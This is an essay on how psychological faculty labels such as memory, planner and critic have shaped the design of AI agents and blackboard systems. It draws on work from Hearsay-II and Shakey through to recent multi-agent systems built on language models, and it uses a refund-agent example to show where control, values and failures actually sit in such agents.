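# How Psychological Faculty Metaphors Have Shaped AI Agent and Oversight Architectures

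## Mental faculties as names for software parts

Older psychology treated the mind as a set of faculties, distinct powers such as memory, will, judgement and imagination, each with its own job. Philosophers divided the mind this way for more than two thousand years before anyone built a computer. Engineers took over much of this vocabulary when they began to write AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025) lists four major components of such an agent: a core that coordinates the rest, a memory module, a planner and a set of tools. "Memory" and "planner" are faculty labels, names of mental faculties that designers have given to software components.

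A label like this is convenient. An engineer who hears that the agent has lost track of an earlier order knows to start with the Memory part. But people also associate the word with human memory, and someone who remembers a promise will usually notice when the other side withdraws it. People can't tell from the name whether the component does anything similar, because that depends on the code. Designers have also named components after intention, deliberation, reflection and even conscience, and each name has led somebody to expect, sometimes correctly, that an agent's decisions, values or faults would be found in a particular component.

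### Faculties before computers

Plato divided the soul into intellect, the nobler emotions and the appetites. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Aristotle's first list had nutrition, perception and mind, while a typical list from the medieval period onwards included perception, memory, will, judgement, intellect and imagination. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, listed more than forty faculties. Philosophers never agreed on the number, partly because they never agreed on what counts as a faculty. The usual rule was that a faculty had to be basic. No one proposed a chess faculty, for example, because more general powers working together could explain the skill. Descartes applied the same rule to remove judgement from the list, because he thought judgements came from the will and the intellect acting together.

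The word "faculty" had two meanings. The faculty of memory could be the ability to remember, or whatever structure in the person makes remembering possible. Descriptions of software have inherited this ambiguity. "The agent has memory" can mean that the agent uses on Tuesday what a customer wrote on Monday, or only that a file named memory.txt exists, which does not guarantee the ability to remember.

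At the end of the eighteenth century Franz Joseph Gall, the physician behind phrenology, proposed that the mind has separate faculties for music, mathematics and other specific subjects. He thought the general faculties of older theories, which work on any subject matter, were fictions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later called the general kind horizontal and Gall's kind vertical. *whirring away*, in the London Review of Books, illustrates the horizontal kind with memory, where remembering a number is the same process as remembering a dance step. Fodor's "module" is a modern version of Gall's idea, a mechanism that accepts only a narrow range of inputs and has little access to information elsewhere in the mind. Low-level vision is the standard candidate. Fodor thought the modules were more or less the perceptual systems and did not include reasoning and decision-making. Evolutionary psychologists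 have since argued for many more modules on a looser definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

Almost every faculty label in an AI agent is horizontal, meaning that it names an ability used across many subjects. A Planner, for example, can plan refunds, holidays or chemical syntheses. Fodor did not expect to find separate modules for horizontal faculties, which is at least a mild reason for caution about diagrams that put planning and judging in separate boxes.

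Two other remarks in Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) apply rather well to software. The first is that having a memory means having some sort of mechanism, much as one has a liver, rather than holding a particular set of beliefs. The second is that, for a faculty psychologist, observable behaviour is an interaction effect, produced by several mechanisms running at once. We therefore can't tell from a piece of bad behaviour alone which mechanism went wrong.

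### Two old objections

The main complaint against faculties was that they explain nothing. The Greek physician Galen held that writers call a cause a faculty when they do not know what it really is. A harsher version, which goes back to Leibniz, is that a faculty merely restates what it should explain, as when someone says that people can reason because they have a faculty of reason. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, described the mistake as confusing classification with explanation.

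Galen's complaint is the less troubling one, because a placeholder does no harm if someone later explains what it stands for. Computers seemed to make that possible. From the 1950s on, psychologists could say what function a faculty computes, by what steps, and on what kind of representation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this as one reason interest in faculties revived. A running program always has some code behind the name, so the placeholder is never entirely empty. But the code may do less than the name suggests, and people may go on reasoning from the name rather than from what the code does.

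The other classic objection is to explaining the mind by an inner agent. Suppose someone explains how a person copes with a situation by positing a control centre in the head that surveys the scene and issues orders. The control centre then has to reason, which is the ability that needed explaining. If it reasons by using its own control centre, the explanation never ends. Philosophers call the inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online work on cybernetics and philosophy, raises the objection against any account of the mind as a control centre, including ones that look more scientific than Descartes' soul.

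The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered the regress objection in 1978 by describing how AI programmers work. A programmer starts with a task described in mental terms, such as understanding questions in English, and divides the computer into subsystems that also have mental-sounding jobs: evaluators, rememberers, overseers. Dennett readily calls these homunculi. But the programmer then breaks each one into smaller and less clever ones, until the last ones only have to pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can do that, so the regress stops. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, still thought this account basically right but regretted picturing the subsystems as a committee with clear reporting lines. On his later view, brain cells compete with one another for resources and influence, while the parts of a computer are given their electricity and processor time.

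The reply is good only if each inner agent is simpler than the one that contains it. Dividing a clever system into three equally clever boxes on a flow chart does not help explain how the system works.

### McDermott's renaming test

AI researchers had meanwhile found the same emptiness in their own code. McDermott (1976) harshly criticized colleagues for it in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* and, according to Paine (2009), admitted the same fault. One of the paper's three main targets was the "wishful mnemonic", which Paine describes as an identifier that records what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what the research should establish. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

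The best-known example concerns a semantic network, a data structure in which labelled links join named nodes. In one such network, an IS-A link joined the node HAPPINESS to the node STATE-OF-MIND, which a reader would take for a small piece of psychology. McDermott proposed replacing the descriptive names with gensyms, arbitrary symbols generated by the Lisp programming language, and seeing whether the programmer still admired the result. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which in McDermott's words "looks much more dubious". Apart from the names, there is only a link between two tokens and whatever the rest of the program does when it follows a link of that type. If the program does very little with it, the network contained little information about happiness even before the renaming.

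*Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, takes the test further by renaming everything. The line becomes G1071(G1072, G1073), and no reader could tell whether it was about happiness or hamburgers. Deleted names "don't grow back". This standard is probably too strict for ordinary software. A payroll program with every identifier scrambled would still pay the right wages, even if no stranger could tell what it was for. Illegible names are not a fault if the system's behaviour never depended on anyone reading them. McDermott's standard was fairer because it only puts the burden of proof on the person who chose the name, who is guilty "until proven innocent". A component might still turn out to deserve its label.

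*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) revived the point for machine learning, where "learning" is one of the borrowed words. Mitchell collected examples from people who knew the systems well. An IBM executive said the company's Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a lead researcher on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, spoke of when AlphaGo "thought" it would win. Mitchell also applied McDermott's term to tests. The General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark measures performance on a particular set of tasks, but when programs beat the human scores on it, headlines announced that Microsoft's model had outdone humans at understanding language.

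Mitchell accepts that experts know these names are shorthand, but argues that the shorthand misleads the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. The headlines are decent evidence that it misleads the public. For the claim about experts, Mitchell has only quotations, which would look much the same if the speakers had just been talking loosely to an audience. Language models have become far more capable since 2021, but that doesn't justify the practice, because a name is not evidence of an ability even when the system turns out to have it. The practice is deeply rooted in the field. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints, the AI researcher Phil Agre wrote that the field's practical purpose is to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary".

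Psychologists' finding that people have a short-term memory is a doubtful reason to give that label to part of an agent, because psychology had already borrowed from computing. Mitchell recounts that in the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists adopted a model of the mind as a kind of computer that takes in, stores, processes and puts out information. To illustrate George Miller's finding that people can repeat back about seven unrelated items, Fodor describes a box in the head from which things fall out when it gets too full. He calls it "a piece of hardware, one might say", though he does not endorse the picture.

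Psychology and computing borrowed from each other early on. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, cite 1940s publications with titles like "Electrical Memory" and "It Thinks With Electrons", and point out that a "computer" was originally a person who did calculations. By the 1980s the borrowing was so settled that *Machinery of the Mind* could mention chips called "memory" as an example of how scientists naturally talk. An agent diagram's agreement with a psychology textbook is therefore weaker support than it looks, because some of the ideas they share came to psychology from computer engineering.

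### Language models and the software around them

Most agents in current use are built on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The model takes in some text and computes a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Apart from any randomness in choosing among likely continuations, the output depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use doesn't change. The context is all the text the model receives for a given call, and its maximum size is called the context window.

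van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write this as a function:

f(p) → a

Here p is the prompt, or input text, and a is the answer. In principle, nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chat program appears to remember the previous question because the software around the model sends the earlier text again. This software, called the scaffold (or "harness" in the textbook), assembles the prompt, processes the answer, runs tools such as a database search, stores text, and determines when to call the model again. The textbook defines an agent as the model plus the scaffold.

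"Short-term memory" in such an agent is typically the context window, according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), so the term refers to the text the scaffold sends the model in a given call. "Self-reflection" usually means that the scaffold calls the same model again and instructs it to criticise its first answer. Van Duijn and colleagues call that term "somewhat anthropomorphic" and leave open what ("not who") is doing the reflecting, the model or the scaffold.

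If an agent's Planner and Critic are both calls to one large model, they fail Dennett's condition, because each box contains the whole model and so is no simpler than the thing it is supposed to help explain. This doesn't lead to an infinite regress, since the work inside the model comes down to multiplying and adding numbers. But the diagram stops far short of that level of detail, so explaining the agent's good sense by pointing to its Planner leaves nearly all of it unexplained.

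### Three questions that need no mental words

Even without the labels, people who want to steer or repair an agent need to know where to look. Three terms cover most of what they need to know.

The locus of control is the component or rule whose output decides what the system does next. It can move during a run, and it is often an ordinary line of scaffold code. The locus of values is anything that, if changed, would change which outcomes the system pursues or avoids. A system may have several at once. The point of failure is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the bad outcome. Because any mistake could be traced back indefinitely, this should include only steps that the people who build and run the system could have done differently.

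Each of these questions is about what would happen if somebody changed something, so an engineer can test an answer by making the change and running the system again. That is not possible with a question like "does the Critic have good judgement?" until someone defines what would count as good judgement.

### A refund agent with its labels removed

Imagine a shop that uses an agent to handle refund requests. Its designers have given it three named parts, Planner, Memory and Critic, and a run goes like this:

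1. A customer writes in. The scaffold puts together a prompt from the message, the order record, the shop's refund policy and the contents of Memory, adds an instruction to plan a response, and calls the model. This is the Planner. Its output is a short list of steps ending in a proposed payment.
2. The scaffold calls the same model again, with the proposal, the same policy and Memory text, and an instruction to look for mistakes. This is the Critic. Its output begins with APPROVE or REJECT.
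3. On APPROVE, the scaffold pays. On REJECT, it goes back to the Planner for a new proposal and pays that one.
4. The scaffold adds a line about the case to Memory.

We can rename the parts "model call A", "text file" and "model call B". This is enough of a test for a toy example, but a real product would need a longer one, with a seven-field form for every label.

Of the renamed parts, memory loses the most when it is called a text file, because nobody expects a text file to recall the relevant fact at the right moment or let an outdated one fade. A line stays in the file until something deletes it, and it can affect a refund only if the scaffold copies it into a prompt. Fodor's remark about memory applies almost literally. The file is a body of statements, and the mechanism that would make it a memory by selecting, retrieving and discarding them is in the scaffold, if it exists at all.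 In this agent, the scaffold just copies everything. The plain name also makes it easier to see that anyone whose words end up in the file, including customers, can influence later refunds.

Renaming the "Planner" to "model call A" removes the suggestion of foresight. The model may have compared several courses of action before it produced its list of steps, or it may have produced the sort of list that usually follows such a message. The name "Planner" was never evidence for either. But the scaffold does act on the list, and changing the list changes the agent's behaviour, so "Planner" was a reasonable name for the model's role, if not for its ability.

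The label "critic" matters most, because people relax when they hear that a second party has checked something. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) expresses the usual expectation when it credits self-reflection mechanisms with enabling an agent to "detect errors, revise its strategy" and adapt. The name "model call B" would not create that expectation. The critic uses the same weights as call A with a different instruction, so it is not a second party, and an error that stems from the weights may well appear in both calls. The different instruction could still easily bring out an objection that call A missed, but how often it does so has to be measured. Call B also cannot stop a payment by itself. In the refund agent, call B supplies a verdict and a rule in the scaffold puts it into effect, much as Descartes thought that judgement needed both an intellect and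 a will.

Suppose that in December a manager extends the returns period from 30 days to 60 for the holidays, and a line saying so goes into the agent's text file. The extension ends in January, but the line stays. In March a customer asks for a £900 refund on day 50. Call A treats the line as a valid exception to the 30-day policy and proposes the refund, call B receives the same line and approves, and the scaffold wrongly pays.

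By the definition above, the failure occurred in January, when no person or process removed the stale line. None of the three labels covers that step, so anyone thinking in terms of them will say that the Critic failed and look for a better one. A sharper call B might have flagged the line, but only later, and the line would still have been there for the next customer.

The names are also somewhat misleading about which call controls the payment. On the first round, call B's verdict determines whether money leaves the account. If call B rejects the proposal, step 3 pays the new one without a second check, so call A's output then determines the payment. A reader of the diagram would assume that the Critic's verdict is always final, but reading the rule or running one test case in which call B rejects everything would show that it isn't.

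As for values, the shop can change which refunds the agent pays by editing the policy or deleting a line from the text file. It might also do this by telling call B to watch for unfairness to customers instead of fraud, or by switching to a model with different weights. The policy, the text file, call B's prompt and the weights all belong to the locus of values or are candidates for it, and the diagram has no box for them. Adding a part named Conscience would add one more prompt to that list.

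## Blackboard systems: specialists sharing a workspace

In a blackboard system, several specialist programs work on one problem by posting partial solutions to a shared data structure, the blackboard, and revising what they find there. Designers usually explain this by analogy to human experts around a real blackboard, who each step forward when they have something to add. The analogy includes no chairperson, but a running system needs some rule for deciding which program runs next.

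*Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) described an earlier version of the idea, a pattern recogniser made of layers of demons instead of experts. The lower demons look for simple features in the input. Each demon above them stands for one possible answer and shrieks more loudly the better the features fit, and a decision demon at the top picks the loudest. A shriek is just a weighted sum, and the decision demon just finds the largest one, so these inner agents are very simple. Selfridge's reasons for the design were practical. Data is often easier to handle in parallel, and "it is easier to modify an assembly of quasi-independent modules" than a machine whose parts all interact at once.

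### How Hearsay-II worked

The best-known blackboard system is Hearsay-II, a speech recogniser that a team at Carnegie Mellon University developed between 1973 and 1976. It answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) explains that speech is noisy and the rules for interpreting it are incomplete, so the program had to keep many competing guesses at once.

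The blackboard's levels run from acoustic measurements through short segments of sound, syllables, words and word sequences to phrases. Each hypothesis sits at one level and has a start and end time, a credibility rating from 0 to 100, and a label such as FELDMAN.

The specialists, called knowledge sources, never call one another. One proposes syllables from segments, another looks up words that contain those syllables, and another checks a string of words against the grammar. They are narrow in the way Gall's faculties were. Each has a condition, which tests whether the blackboard holds anything it can use, and an action, which adds or changes hypotheses. The system runs them in a cycle:

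1. The scheduler calculates a priority for every activity waiting in its queues (the agenda) and runs the one with the highest.
2. If that activity is a condition program, it inspects the blackboard and may put an action in the queue, with a note of which hypotheses triggered it and what it will probably change.
3. If the activity is an action, it writes to the blackboard. A separate program, the blackboard monitor, detects the change and queues any condition program registered for changes of that kind.

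The priority is an estimate of how much an action will help to recognise the whole utterance. It depends on the credibility and length of the best hypotheses at each level and in each stretch of time. It also depends on how much processing has happened since those hypotheses appeared, so a promising hypothesis counts for less if it leads to no progress.

### One question, 39 steps

Erman and colleagues publish the record of a run on the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which takes 2.25 seconds to say. The first five steps turn the sound into segments, then syllables, then 90 candidate words. The candidates include four of the six spoken words, but not ANY or FEIGENBAUM, and the other 86 are wrong.

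At step 6 a knowledge source joins words that can stand next to each other and posts four starting points: ARE at the beginning of the utterance (rated 97), AND FELDMAN at the end (90), EIGHT (85) and SHAW AND MARVIN (75). All four pass the grammar check. The scheduler then picks ARE to extend. The grammar allows 292 words after it, and a comparison with the sound eliminates 277 of them. The highest-rated remaining word is REDDY (85), the surname of one of the system's designers, well ahead of the correct word, ANY (65).

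ARE REDDY now has a rating of 91, the highest among the phrases open to extension, but the scheduler doesn't always pursue the top-rated phrase, and it turns to AND FELDMAN instead. Among the 100 words that could come before AND FELDMAN, FEIGENBAUM fits the sound best, with a rating of 80. That is lower than REDDY's rating, but FEIGENBAUM is a much longer word and the priority calculation favours length. Over the next cycles, the system adds BY in front of FEIGENBAUM, then ANY in front of BY at step 25. The joining program finds that ANY is also the last word of ARE ANY, a phrase left over from step 13, and merges the two phrases into a complete sentence.

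The system spends eleven more steps exploring competing phrases such as ARE REDDY CITED BY but finds no better sentence. A knowledge source called STOP ends the search at step 38, and the system turns the sentence into a database query at step 39.

Both missing words came from the level above, which used the grammar to propose them and the sound to confirm them. The strongest argument for the design is that the word-lookup program could miss a third of the sentence without causing the system to fail, because other specialists filled in what it missed.

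### The experts do not choose their turns

The knowledge source that predicts neighbouring words also had an activity queued for SHAW AND MARVIN, but the scheduler never ran it. In terms of the picture, an expert saw something useful and offered to contribute but was never called on.

Erman and colleagues write that activity on the blackboard activates a knowledge source, "rather than explicit calls from other KSs or some central sequencing mechanism". A page later they describe the scheduler that picks every action. The two passages are compatible if blackboard activity puts an action in the queue and the scheduler decides whether it runs. In HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), a rival system of the time, the control module had built-in knowledge of each specialist. Hearsay-II's scheduler had none and worked from the notes attached to queued actions, so programmers could add or remove a specialist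 without rewriting the others. Hearsay-II therefore had the kind of flexibility that the picture of independent experts leads people to expect.

The specialist programs don't watch the blackboard themselves, because a monitor does that. They also can't respond freely at every level. An earlier version let programs at the sound, syllable and word levels react to each other's guesses as they appeared. This worked worse because the ratings at those levels were too poor to guide a search. On average, the correct word ranked between fourth and fifth against about 20 rivals. The designers therefore ran the lower levels in a fixed order and let programs respond opportunistically only when working on word sequences and phrases. They also wrote "policy" knowledge sources, which do no speech recognition and only limit how many hypotheses the others create. A trivial change to one of these forces the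 whole higher-level search to run from left to right.

Erman and colleagues ran two experiments that changed the order in which Hearsay-II's specialists worked but left the specialists themselves unchanged. In one, 29% of test sentences contained an error when the system followed the scheduler's priorities. When it instead ran every triggered action in no particular order, the figure rose to 48%, and processing took more than twice as long. In the other, starting from the most credible word sequences anywhere in the utterance gave an error rate of 33%, compared with 53% when working from left to right. A good part of Hearsay-II's competence therefore came from its scheduling, which has no counterpart in the image of specialists sharing a blackboard.

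The finished system had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. On 23 new utterances from one speaker, it misrecognized at least one word in 19% and produced the wrong database query for 9% (two utterances). DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, had asked for under 10%.

Another Carnegie Mellon program, HARPY, did better on the same task, getting 5% of queries wrong and using about a third as much computation. Its designers compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes. The program searched this network for the path that best matched the sound, without specialists posting guesses about words and phrases. Erman and colleagues attributed HARPY's better results to a wider search, better rules for the joins between words, and more debugging. They expected that a single network would become hard to extend as tasks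 called for more kinds of knowledge, but conceded that once someone finds a good specific method for a problem, the flexibility of a blackboard may no longer be worthwhile.

### A second blackboard for the scheduler

By the mid-1980s there were enough of these systems for a general account. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, distinguishes the blackboard model, the underlying idea, from the blackboard framework, which extends the model to "bridge the gap between a model and working systems". The experts around the board are part of the model. A programmer who has only the model must still work out what the components are and how they behave when the program runs.

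Barbara Hayes-Roth's *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (1985) defines the "control problem" as deciding which possible action a system should perform at each point, and treats it as fundamental to all cognitive processes. The architecture separates control problems from domain problems, such as working out what a speaker said, and gives control its own blackboard and knowledge sources. These knowledge sources post strategy decisions, such as a temporary preference for actions that extend long phrases, which change how the system rates the waiting actions. Strategy in Hearsay-II was spread across a formula, some hand-set parameters and the policy knowledge sources, whereas a control blackboard records it as an entry that a programmer can read and the system can replace during a run.

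Barbara Hayes-Roth had already worked with Frederick Hayes-Roth, one of Hearsay-II's designers, on a model of planning that kept decisions about how to use resources in a separate part of the blackboard. Hearsay-III, a successor to Hearsay-II, had also kept scheduling decisions on a second blackboard. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) showed that BB1, the software version of the 1985 design, could combine hierarchical planning, opportunistic choice and reasoning back from goals in one program.

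BB1 schedules both sets of specialists with one basic loop, which rates all the waiting actions, domain and control alike, against the decisions currently posted and runs the best. This prevents a regress in which each set of specialists needs another to schedule it. The loop is much simpler than the strategies it carries out, so Dennett's condition holds.

### Into psychology and back

Psychologists took an interest in Hearsay-II almost at once. Erman and colleagues report that David Rumelhart proposed a similar model of human reading, and that Donald Norman thought the system matched his intuitions about "the form of a general cognitive processing structure". The most influential borrowing came in 1988, when the psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that drew openly on blackboard systems. According to the theory, many specialised processes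 in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for a shared workspace that holds only a small amount of information at a time. The information in the workspace is available to all the processes, and it is what a person is conscious of.

Engineers then turned Baars's theory back into software in LIDA, a cognitive architecture (a general design for a whole mind). Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, a review that grades how much of each older mechanism survives in current agents, explain that small programs called codelets form coalitions in LIDA, which compete for limited access to the workspace. The system broadcasts the winner's content to the memory and action processes, and the results affect which content gets in later. Because Baars's theory drew partly on a speech recogniser from the 1970s, designers who cite the psychology of consciousness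 in favour of a shared workspace are partly citing earlier engineering.

The workspace that AI took back from psychology differs somewhat from the one psychology had borrowed. In Hearsay-II, actions compete for scarce processor time, while the blackboard itself has room for dozens of contradictory hypotheses. In LIDA, the content competes for a place in the workspace, and most of it never gets in. A change on Hearsay-II's blackboard triggers only the programs registered for that kind of change, whereas a LIDA broadcast also reaches processes that have not registered for it.

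A workspace in Baars's sense must therefore limit how much it can hold at once. Candidates must compete for the space on some measure of importance, and the winning content must be broadcast to the other components and be able to change what they do next. A shared log that every agent can read and write provides only the broadcast. A full context window has limited space, but a scaffold that makes room by deleting the oldest text does not select content by importance. One test for a workspace is to raise the limit. If the system behaves just as before, the limit was not forcing candidates to compete.

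Some language-model agents have parts of this. Fan and Lan examined 42 specialised systems, including one called Global Workspace Agents, which they list under competitive selection and broadcast. They found no system that combined competition, broadcast, a limit on content and learning about what to admit, and they list this combination as one of five gaps still open in July 2026.

### The 2025 revival

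Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt the blackboard with language models as the specialists. For each question, their system, LbMAS, uses a model to generate a few experts suited to it, each with a title and a short description. It adds these to five standing agents: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. Each agent is a prompt plus one of two models, Llama-3.1-70b or Qwen-2.5-72b, which the scaffold picks at random.

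A round starts with the control unit, which is another call to a language model. It receives the question, the contents of the blackboard and the agents' descriptions, and returns a list of agents to run. Each of these gets the whole blackboard as its prompt, and the scaffold posts its output. The run ends when the decider gives an answer or after four rounds. If no answer has come by then, every agent proposes one, and the scaffold gives each proposal aᵢ the score

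V(aᵢ) = Σ sim(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

where sim measures how alike two answers are. The highest score wins, so the system returns the answer that most resembles the rest.

The standing agents have very different powers. The critic posts its objections as messages on the board, and they affect the result only if a later call uses them. The conflict-resolver identifies agents whose messages contradict each other, and those agents discuss the conflict, in a private area if necessary, and post new messages. The cleaner can delete other agents' messages, which changes the prompt of every later call, and the decider can end the run.

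In Hearsay-II, a programmer coded the condition under which each specialist could act, and the scheduler ranked the actions whose conditions were met. The agents in LbMAS have no conditions of their own, so the control unit does both jobs using descriptions such as "critic". Control now depends on a model's weights and prompt instead of a formula that an engineer could inspect. The specialists are also different, because planning and criticising are horizontal faculties and each agent uses a general model that could attempt the whole question alone.

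The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LbMAS, for ChatEval (an older system in which models debate in a fixed arrangement), and for a single Qwen model told to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Test | LbMAS | ChatEval | Qwen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.35 | 84.21 | 84.82 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.43 | 93.25 | 92.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 54.04 | 51.26 | 44.94 |
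| BBH (reasoning about dates) | 90.00 | 90.00 | 87.20 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 72.80 | 70.20 | 76.40 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.46 | 94.46 | 94.46 |
| Average | 81.68 | 80.56 | 80.09 |

Han and Zhang report that their blackboard system scores 4.33 points higher than single models that write out their reasoning. That figure averages the leads over Qwen and the weaker Llama. The lead over Qwen alone is 1.59 points, and most of it comes from GPQA-Diamond. On MATH, Qwen alone scores higher than the blackboard system, apparently because the system chooses models at random and so gives Llama about half the agents' work. The blackboard raised the MATH score from 76.4 to 78.6 when every agent used Qwen, but lowered it from 62.2 to 58.4 when every agent used Llama. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the absolute scores matter less than these comparisons.

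Researchers usually measure the computation these systems use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On MATH, LbMAS used 4.7 million tokens, compared with 5.5 million for ChatEval and 13 to 17 million for two systems that first search for a good arrangement of agents. MultiPersona, a simpler debate system, used 2.2 million and scored 65.8.

The most informative experiment removed the control unit and let each agent decide whether to respond, like the volunteering experts in the blackboard metaphor. Accuracy hardly changed. The agents got about four more questions right out of 1,140 on MMLU, one more out of 500 on MATH and one fewer on GPQA-Diamond. But they used 2.9 to 4.5 times as many tokens. The control unit in LbMAS therefore affects token use much more than accuracy, whereas Hearsay-II made far more errors without its priorities. This is probably because no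 Hearsay-II specialist could recognise a sentence alone, so a great deal depended on running the right one next.

There is little evidence for the individual labels. Scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points when the cleaner only marked redundant messages instead of removing them, which weakly suggests that limiting what is on the board helps. Han and Zhang ran no comparable test for the critic or the conflict-resolver. They describe the process as repeating until the agents reach a consensus, but all the agents agreed on only 29.4% of the MATH questions, compared with 89.8% on MMLU. Allowing more rounds brought no steady improvement.

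LbMAS only partly matches global workspace theory. It broadcasts content, at least to the agents it selects, but little limits what the workspace can hold apart from the cleaner's deletions. Selected agents also don't compete to have their content posted, since the scaffold posts whatever they write.

A 2026 system returned the choice of action to a formula. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, argue that earlier blackboards of language models had no principled way to divide effort between rival approaches, so an early mistake could dominate everything after it. ARIADNE writes programs for programming contests. Its blackboard stores constraints, candidate strategies, failed tests and notes on repairs, while a tree search determines which draft to work on next. The search scores each draft u that grew out of an earlier draft v as

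X(u) + C √( ln(N(v) + 1) / N(u) )

where X(u) is the average reward that u has led to so far, N counts visits, and C is a constant. The second term is large for drafts the search has seldom tried, so a weak start does not rule a draft out for good. With the model GPT-4o, ARIADNE solved 7 of the 13 problems from a 2025 regional contest in Shenyang within five submissions each, and the best rival system solved 5. That result belongs to the search and the blackboard together, and doesn't show how much either contributed.

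An engineer would look for ARIADNE's locus of values in its reward, which is 0.6 times a score for correctness, plus 0.2 times a score for speed and 0.2 times a score for code quality. Anyone who wants faster programs can raise the weight on speed and run the search again.

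## Planners and BDI agents: beliefs, desires and intentions

Unlike a blackboard scheduler, which picks one action at a time, a planner works out a whole sequence of actions before the system takes the first one. This suits a robot that has to do things in the right order.

### A planner and an executive

The best-known early robot with a planner was Shakey, an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera, a rangefinder and no arm. A team at the Stanford Research Institute worked on it from 1966 to 1972, in half a dozen rooms furnished with large painted blocks. The final version of its software had four layers (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017).

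The lowest layer held commands such as ROLL and PAN, which drove the hardware. Above it came intermediate actions such as going through a door. Each of these was a Markov table, a list of conditions with an action beside each one. The program scans down the list to the first true condition, performs the action beside it, and starts again from the top. In plain words, the table for going through a door reads:

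| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| In front of the door, and it is open | Go through |
| Near the door, and it is open | Line up with the doorway |
| Near the door, and nobody knows if it is open | Take a picture of the door |
| The door is closed | Stop and report failure |
| Anything else | Drive to a point near the door |

The third layer was the planner, STRIPS. It used means-ends analysis on a world model made of logical statements, such as inroom(o1, r2) for "box o1 is in room r2". Suppose the goal is to have the box in room r1. STRIPS compares the goal with the model and looks for an action that would remove the difference, in this case pushing the box through the connecting door. To do that, the robot must be next to the box and the door must be open. Any precondition that doesn't follow from the model becomes a new goal, and STRIPS works backwards until it reaches an action that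 the robot can perform at once.

The top layer, PLANEX, was the executive, which carried out the plan and monitored the results. If something went wrong, it could replan from that point and reuse parts of the old plan. It could also take advantage of Shakey being closer to its goal than expected. Peter Hart, one of the builders, considers this a critical part of the software because things often go wrong for a physical robot, a problem that never arises for a program that only prints its plans.

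Control of the robot moved between STRIPS, PLANEX and a Markov table many times in a single errand. STRIPS set the order of the actions, PLANEX determined whether the robot continued with them, and the Markov table chose each movement based on the conditions at that moment. A reader going by the names alone would probably think STRIPS was in control.

### What the word "execution" may have hidden

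Many later planning systems had a simpler executive than Shakey's. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, summed up the usual arrangement as "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb". The executive runs the plan as a computer runs a program. It checks only the conditions the planner has listed, and when it runs into a problem it stops and returns control to the planner.

Agre and Chapman had four objections. Constructing such plans takes an impractical amount of computation, as Chapman had proved for some formal versions of the problem. Other agents change the world while the plan is running. A dumb executive needs every detail specified in advance, and real activity has too many details to specify. Finally, something has to connect the symbols in the plan with actual objects. The step PUT-ON(A,B) is easy if every object has a bar code on it, but picking out the right suitcase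 at an airport can take a lot of knowledge that the plan doesn't contain.

Opportunities are especially hard to plan for. If someone is walking to the kitchen to fetch a pen, a closed kitchen door is an obstacle, and a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen is an opportunity. A careful planner might well include a test for the closed door but is much less likely to include one for the pen.

Agre and Chapman suspected that the word "execution" had made all this harder to see, writing that it "exerted a continual unspoken pressure on the attention of AI people". People who execute an order follow it to the letter, so the word suggests that the thinking is already over. They traced the word to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram.

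In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre traces the division between planner and executive to Descartes, who separated the mind, which contemplates mathematical ideas, from the body, which is physical machinery. The founders of computational psychology rejected his claim that the mind stands outside physical causes. They held that the mind is mathematical and that the brain carries out the mathematics. But they kept his picture of thought as something that happens inside, away from the world. A planner reasoning over its world model fits that picture, and the executive, which carries out the plan, corresponds to the body. Agre's evidence that this division influenced research is that AI researchers worked extensively on constructing plans but generally assumed that executing one was little more than running a program.

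The imbalance was real, but its cause is hard to establish. Shakey's builders called PLANEX an executive and still put a lot of work into what happens when a plan goes wrong, so the word did not lead everyone to neglect execution. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, points to a more mundane influence, which is that Shakey and a few similar robots provided a framework in which other researchers could work on planning without a robot, or even any data from one. Researchers who never run their plans on a robot have little reason to study execution, whatever they call it.

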